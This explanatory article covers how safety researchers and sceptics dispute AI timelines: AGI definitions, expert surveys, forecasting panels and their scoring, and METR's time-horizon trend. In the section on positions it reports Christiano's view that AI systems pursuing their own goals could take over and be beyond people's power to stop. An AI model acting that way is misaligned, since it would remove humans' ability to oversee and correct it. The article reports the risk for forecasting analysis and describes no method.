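# How AI timelines and capability forecasts are disputed between safety researchers and sceptics

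## What is being forecast, and who disagrees

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters express it as a probability distribution, with some chance of arrival next year, a greater chance within a decade, and some chance that it arrives in the next century or never. The level discussed most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary widely, and some of the disagreement over dates is due solely to these differences.

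The forecasts mostly concern large language models. A developer trains such a model on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to answer questions, write software and work through long tasks with little supervision. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, follow timelines closely because the safeguards they favour (laws, security, methods for keeping a system under human control) take years to put in place. Sceptics doubt the short timelines, the evidence for them, or the companies' claims about their own products.

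AI timelines have shortened considerably overall. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years, and a "long" one meant no sign of AGI for thirty years, if it came this century at all. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, as the policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in an essay that the philosopher Toby Ord summarises in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

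### Four questions behind one date

The question "When will AGI arrive?" combines several things that can occur separately. One is ability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it a clear task and can check the answer. Most published measurements are of ability, because a computer can mark the results.

A model that does well on tests may still be unreliable in real work. A program that solves a hard problem four times in five looks impressive on a test but is awkward to use in an office, where somebody has to find the failures. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts built on test results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He found that real work was messier and that the models managed much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied. He used little or no data from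 Anthropic, which had not released anything as detailed.

Organisations also have to adopt the system. A firm has to buy it, trust it and rearrange its work around it, and a hospital or a bank also has to satisfy a regulator. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues therefore treat technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate forecasting targets.

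Debate over the past month has centred on whether AI will speed up its own development. If models help to build better models, which then do the same work faster, progress could keep accelerating. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call its extreme form, in which ability rises sharply within months, an intelligence explosion. On November 5, 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI's researchers soon afterwards found only a small increase on a similar measure at their own company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

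A forecaster can be bullish on one of these questions and doubtful about the next. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point in September 2026 when discussing a chart of how much research work Anthropic hands to its models. He wrote that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. Automating the process need not speed up progress, and faster progress need not set off recursive self-improvement.

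### How the definition moves the date

Forecasters predict dates for different events. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, defines its main milestones by what an AI company would choose to do and avoids the word AGI for them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" this way, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR). Dates for the automated coder come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are terms from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record on general forecasting questions) and the public. The Korean blogger Jason Lee summarises its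 definition of AGI in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?", 2026).

| Milestone | What has to be true | Central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (November 2026) | Lifland and colleagues |
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland), as of April 2026 | Lifland and colleagues; AI Futures Project |
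| Transformative AI, in Ord's sense | AI could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | Forethought |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AGI, in LEAP's sense | AI beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 | Lee |
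| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

The SAR is a harder milestone than the automated coder, and its date is earlier only because the April figures are out of date. The group changed its mind in November, largely because of METR's report.

In the same survey, the median dates (those with even odds on either side) for HLMI and full automation of labour are 69 years apart, though the two sound like nearly the same thing. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Asking about occupations instead of tasks seems, on its own, to have made the forecast dates decades later.

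Better definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people in the same organisation with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

A forecast of AGI can't be checked unless it defines the term. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, came out on October 8 with nine forecasts for the following year. The ninth, in the list *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." The review is more accountable than most, with public grades for 69 earlier forecasts, of which 33 were hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. One of the misses was a forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents. Agents did buy things, but nobody could show that any retailer had passed 5%. Readers could learn from that miss because the forecast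 set a threshold to test.

"AGI 2027" sets no such threshold, so at the end of next year people will be able to disagree about whether it came true, with no way to settle the matter. This problem has already arisen. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that current systems should count as AGI, a bar he considers a little low. Lee calls the forecast impossible to score but allows two excuses for it. It may be more a tenth-anniversary flourish than a measurement, and leaving the term open is arguably honest when the answer depends on the definition. The second excuse is weaker, because a forecaster who thinks the answer depends on the definition can publish two definitions with a date for each.

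### The positions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecaster with a short timeline. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029; he now expects one in 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland moved from about 2030 to 2027 in response to the same news. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Lifland's change of mind in his newsletter thezvi, is less sure, putting the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

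Paul Christiano describes a risk more than he predicts a date. He helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He acknowledges that no quantitative model supports any percentage for this risk. Mother Jones noted that even among safety researchers, most still expect dangers of that size in a few years, not within months.

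Ord belongs to the same community and thinks that short versus long timelines is the wrong argument to have. His own median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He sees similar uncertainty in other people's forecasts. A distribution that Kokotajlo published before the November update, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030 and its 80% interval stretched past 2050. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, the scenario that made Kokotajlo famous, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. At least until last month, then, the "short" and "wide" camps overlapped more than the headlines suggest.

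Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to come slowly, whatever the models can do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to matter, but they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. Narayanan predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs will cause no sudden break, because people will still do the work between those tasks, which nobody can write down as instructions.

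Other sceptics doubt the technology itself. Gary Marcus says in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that language models remain unreliable and that making them bigger brings diminishing returns. He favours hybrids of neural networks and older, rule-based methods. His first prediction is "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", which contradicts the State of AI Report's forecast only if AGI has the same meaning in both. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, also doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence, because he thinks text alone teaches a system too little about how the physical world behaves.

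The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further than either man. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and talk of coming superintelligence as hype that distracts from harms people already suffer. They think asking when AGI will arrive is a bad question, so they offer no timeline to compare with the others.

Company leaders mostly gave early dates, some of which are now arriving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Two months later Anthropic told the White House's science office to expect, by late 2026 or early 2027, systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical reply, came from Redwood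 Research, a safety organisation. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* recounts that, also in early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years off. These leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have the most to gain from a general belief that AGI is near.

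None of these positions determines a person's view on regulation. Narayanan expects no intelligence explosion but still thinks regulators should closely examine fully closed loops in which AI develops AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, considers the debate about self-improvement extreme and oversimplified, yet in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) he supports laws to keep humans in control of how AI companies develop their systems. Views on regulation also depend on values and tolerance for risk. Sarma and colleagues write that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

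### Early predictions that failed

AI researchers have made confident forecasts since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither forecast was close to coming true by its deadline.

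Sceptics conclude that eminent insiders with working programs mistook success on narrow, tidy problems for the start of something general. They suspect that people who extrapolate from today's test scores are repeating the mistake. Safety researchers answer that a missed date is weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Safety researchers also see a risk in giving single dates. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole community if 2027 passes uneventfully, because so many news outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a firm prediction.

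## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Polling hundreds or thousands of researchers should even out the enthusiasm of individual forecasters such as Simon and Minsky, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the field shares. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an early survey from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075.

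Researchers have since collected opinion in two ways. In surveys, they question many AI specialists who have done little preparation. In panels and tournaments, they ask a smaller group for many forecasts and can score the ones that soon come due.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who recently published in leading AI venues, rather than picking experts itself. It first covered two conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) and since 2023 has covered six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results of the 2023 edition, which drew 2,778 replies. About 15% of the people contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of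 the method by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys.

In the main question, AI Impacts asks respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two randomly assigned formats. In the "fixed-years" format, respondents give the probability that HLMI will be feasible by each of three set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In the "fixed-probabilities" format, they give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

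Three points don't amount to a forecast for every year, so the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI is feasible within t years, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to the nth, the pooled forecast is the plain average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

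The headline date is the year when the pooled probability, F(t), reaches 50%, which needn't match the date a typical respondent would give. Suppose a fifth of the sample sees almost no chance of HLMI this century. The other four-fifths must then average 62.5% before the pooled figure reaches 50%, so a sceptical minority can push the date back by years. Taking the middle respondent's own 50% date would give a different answer from the same replies. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyses the surveys in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls.

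AI Impacts took until September 2026 to publish the December 2024 edition of its survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a 2026 article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, summarises its findings.

| Survey carried out | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
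| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | Portfolio |

(AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey, Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave 2059 for HLMI, and Portfolio repeats that figure.)

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier over the series. Thirteen of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the interval in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The newest date, 2042, is back within the range that Müller and Bostrom reported from their much earlier poll. The polls asked different groups and defined the milestone differently, so the overlap may be partly coincidence, but it is a reason not to describe expert forecasts as having moved steadily earlier.

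A single date also does not show how widely the answers spread. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. The December 2024 answers are now two years old, which is a long time given that the respondents had just moved their date by five years in little more than a year.

### How wording moves the date

In 2023, respondents who were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years put the 50% point 34 years away. Those who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability put it 17 years away. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, so the change in presentation alone moved the date from about 2040 to about 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing usually shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same.

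The gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour is much larger, although it shrank to 56 years in the latest survey. AI Impacts still can't fully explain it. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had respondents think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a late date for all jobs. Curve-fitting also affects the gap. The fixed-years questions usually stop at 50 years, so when a respondent gives less than even odds by then, the 50% date is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

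Mowshowitz found the combination hard to believe, and in thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey* he asked whether respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and the world then to stay roughly normal for generations. The median respondent also gave about even odds to the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. It's difficult to hold that view and also expect a half-century wait before the last jobs are automated. A simpler explanation is that many respondents had no settled date in mind and came up with one based on the details of the question.

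Some polls cover methods instead of dates. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches (using more computing power and data on much the same designs) would yield AGI. This supports Marcus and LeCun on the limits of the technology. It is weaker evidence about timing, because a respondent could think a new idea is necessary and still expect someone to have it soon.

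Some researchers seem to think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk"), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports the results. In the poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. At least 18% must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The poll is small, so its percentages shouldn't carry much weight, but it does show that researchers can hold both views.

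### Who answers

Participation in the AI Impacts survey fell to 10% in the latest edition. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If the nine in ten who didn't reply hold different views, the survey's forecast dates don't represent the field.

Critics suspect that the survey over-represents people who already take dramatic AI scenarios seriously. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made this criticism of the 2023 edition and pointed to its links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction.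 Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought and across the whole sample.

These are good answers to the charge that activists produced the risk figures. They're less direct on timelines, because the comparison with people who had barely thought about the subject concerns only risk. The clearest evidence of bias in the timelines suggests that the survey's dates are too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others, but were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws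 its list from.

Including more AI company staff in expert surveys might change the results considerably. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff and 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Staff use the newest models all day and have probably learned something from it. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and an opinion poll can't separate these two explanations for the gap.

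### Panels and tournaments

Many of the survey questions won't have an answer for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tries to address this by asking both short-term and long-term questions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions. Participants stopped updating their answers on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

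Forecasters in the tournament predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI had arrived, which was the test for whether it had. The median superforecaster put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. Only 12 to 15 experts answered, and they gave 3% and 45.5%. Some superforecasters also forecast AGI under a definition from the website Metaculus, with a median 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

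LEAP, which the institute started in 2025, draws its experts from computer science, economics, policy research and industry, and adds about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a reader who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of dates.

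The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports LEAP's AGI forecast from the spring of 2026. The institute first asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. News reports often shorten the forecast to "2050" and leave out that assumption.

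Multiplying the two answers gives a rough forecast without the assumption. The chance of AGI is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, sometime in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Even under a demanding definition of AGI, the experts have not ruled out its arrival within about thirteen years.

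Superforecasters have changed their position more than the experts have. In 2022 they gave AGI by 2050 less than half the probability that the experts did. Their conditional median in LEAP is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The size of the change is uncertain because the two exercises defined AGI differently and only LEAP's estimates are conditional, but the gap between the groups has closed.

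Metaculus is open to anyone and combines its users' forecasts into a running figure. On July 26, 2026, its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each with about 1,800 forecasters or more. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this type have fallen from about fifty years away to about five, even where the definition includes robotics. 80,000 Hours has doubts about both the definition and the forecasters. A system might do the work of a remote employee but fail the robotics requirement, or it might meet every requirement but be unable to handle long projects or have an original scientific idea. Metaculus users also seem unusually interested in AI, and they choose which questions to answer.

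Question wording also causes problems for panels. In its first report, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists how likely each was to match events. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that the institute had misreported what the answers meant. A reader replying to titotal thought the baseline scenario was already more optimistic about AI than the panellists' median would have been if the institute had asked them differently. Panellists who expected less progress than the baseline had no good option to choose.

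Another post from the same dispute, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), describes a more extreme case from 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance as "one in X" and gave the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to roughly one in 15 million. No effect that large has turned up in a question about AGI dates, but anyone quoting a median from one of these exercises should still include the question.

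### How the forecasts scored

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters in the tournament had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On this question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the domain experts' forecast scores 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad result is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an accurate forecaster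 who gives 2.3% to many events should see about one in 43 of them happen. Repeated misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, where he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined LEAP as a panellist that August. He therefore has a stake in the conclusion, although he counts his own forecasts among the failures.

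| Quantity | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome, on Todd's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Below Todd's | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (length of task a model completes four times in five) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
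| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised company revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading developers by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd counts three of his five formal LEAP forecasts as within the range he had allowed. The other two were much too slow. He thinks only his revenue forecast may prove too high.

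The figures in the LiveCodeBench Pro row are uncertain because a lower pair also circulates: a median forecast of 14%, and a score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the benchmark's "hard" problems. The scores of 53% and 33% can't both be the best result on the same problems at the same date. Most likely, they cover different problems, or one includes a later or better-equipped model. The size of the forecasters' error depends on which score is used, but they guessed too low either way, since even 33% is well above Todd's 23% and came a year before his deadline.

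The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd says that AI "seems" to have solved it, and that full validation could take several years. If the proof fails, the 2054 forecast will look less mistaken, although Todd also points to hundreds of lesser open problems that AI had solved by October.

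Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Whether the misses undermine the long timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reaches a conclusion similar to Todd's, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Does it follow that these experts' AGI dates are too late?

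A sceptic can accept nearly all of Todd's table and still answer no. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all measure test performance, which sceptics consider a poor guide to real work. On that view, the forecasters misjudged how quickly companies would do well on tests, but were right about the modest effect on output and jobs, which is what matters.

Revenue is harder to explain that way. Customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic more than superforecasters expected, months early, and firms don't usually spend that much because of a test score. But spending reflects what buyers hope for as well as what they get. The share of work done with AI's help also exceeded the typical forecast, but by less than two percentage points.

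The correct forecasts on GDP and jobs are weaker evidence than they look, because both camps predicted the same thing. Todd, who believes in fast progress, also wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. These forecasts can favour one camp only for years on which the two disagree, such as the early 2030s.

The misses are also fewer than they appear, because the same few models, improving over the same 18 months, raised the scores in mathematics and programming and attracted the revenue. Someone who failed to foresee that one acceleration would get most of the table wrong. Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That seems too generous, since the people behind all of them watched the same product launches and read one another's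 forecasts.

AI researchers' errors haven't always gone in one direction. AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in 2016 and again in 2022 and 2023, and for 15 of them the expected date had moved later. Moving every 2016 date earlier to correct for the field's supposed caution would therefore have put many of those forecasts further from what researchers expected in 2023.

The people in these surveys may not be the right ones to ask. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and might lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Grace describes the results as rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis, and argues that policy rests on somebody's guess in any case. Superforecasters have proven forecasting skill, but they demonstrated it largely on geopolitical questions that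 resolve within a year or two. On AI they have done worse than the specialists, both on the Olympiad question and in Todd's comparison. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has too few resolved forecasts of any sort to check anyone's record well.

Todd judges that company leaders made the most accurate forecasts. He suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months. However, this rule was fitted in hindsight to one period of fast progress, and the dates for the leaders' largest claims, such as Amodei's for 2026 or 2027, are only now arriving.

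Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated benchmark points as equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%. Extending the recent trend would have given him better forecasts in both cases.

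## Extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters who extend a trend usually start with the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's chart shows that the time horizons of leading models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The AI Futures Project called the test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's January 2026 critique in Transformer. The chart spread widely partly because people who have never looked at a benchmark score can understand hours of human work.

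### From task timings to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. The version it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds and the longest take about 30 hours. Each task consists of written instructions and a program that marks the result, so nobody has to judge the work.

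METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can with the same instructions as the AI. About four people try a typical task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used a value from an expert instead.

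METR then gives the model tools, lets it work through many steps, and runs it about six times on each task. The time the AI takes doesn't affect the horizon, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for eight hours, although people often read it that way.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50% and rises with p. A higher α means a stronger model. The log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. Setting p to 50% gives a horizon of 2^(α/β) minutes, and METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve.

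METR does not use release dates in the fit and adds them only when it draws the chart, so the exponential growth comes from the measurements, not the formula.

### Horizons and doubling times

The first four values below come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1 by METR (2026). In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake and logged it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The next three values postdate that correction and come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon fell from 320 minutes in January to about 294.

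In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On November 20, it published a new chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stands on the new chart.

| Model and release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Source |
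|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | Metavert |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | Metavert |
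| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | Metavert |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | METR; Naam |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About a work week | | Faisal |

People quote very different doubling times for this series, mostly because they start counting in different years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave one of the estimates for 2025 alone.

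| Data window | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025, original tasks | About 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* |
| 2019 to November 2025, old estimates for models before 2023 | 196 days | METR |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days on the old tasks, 131 on the new | METR |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days on the old tasks, 89 on the new | METR |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | Greenblatt |
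| Recent models, on the November 2026 chart | About 3.6 months (110 days) | Faisal |

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering early estimates and raising later ones steepened the trend, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth without any new breakthrough. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones probably follow a slightly different trend.

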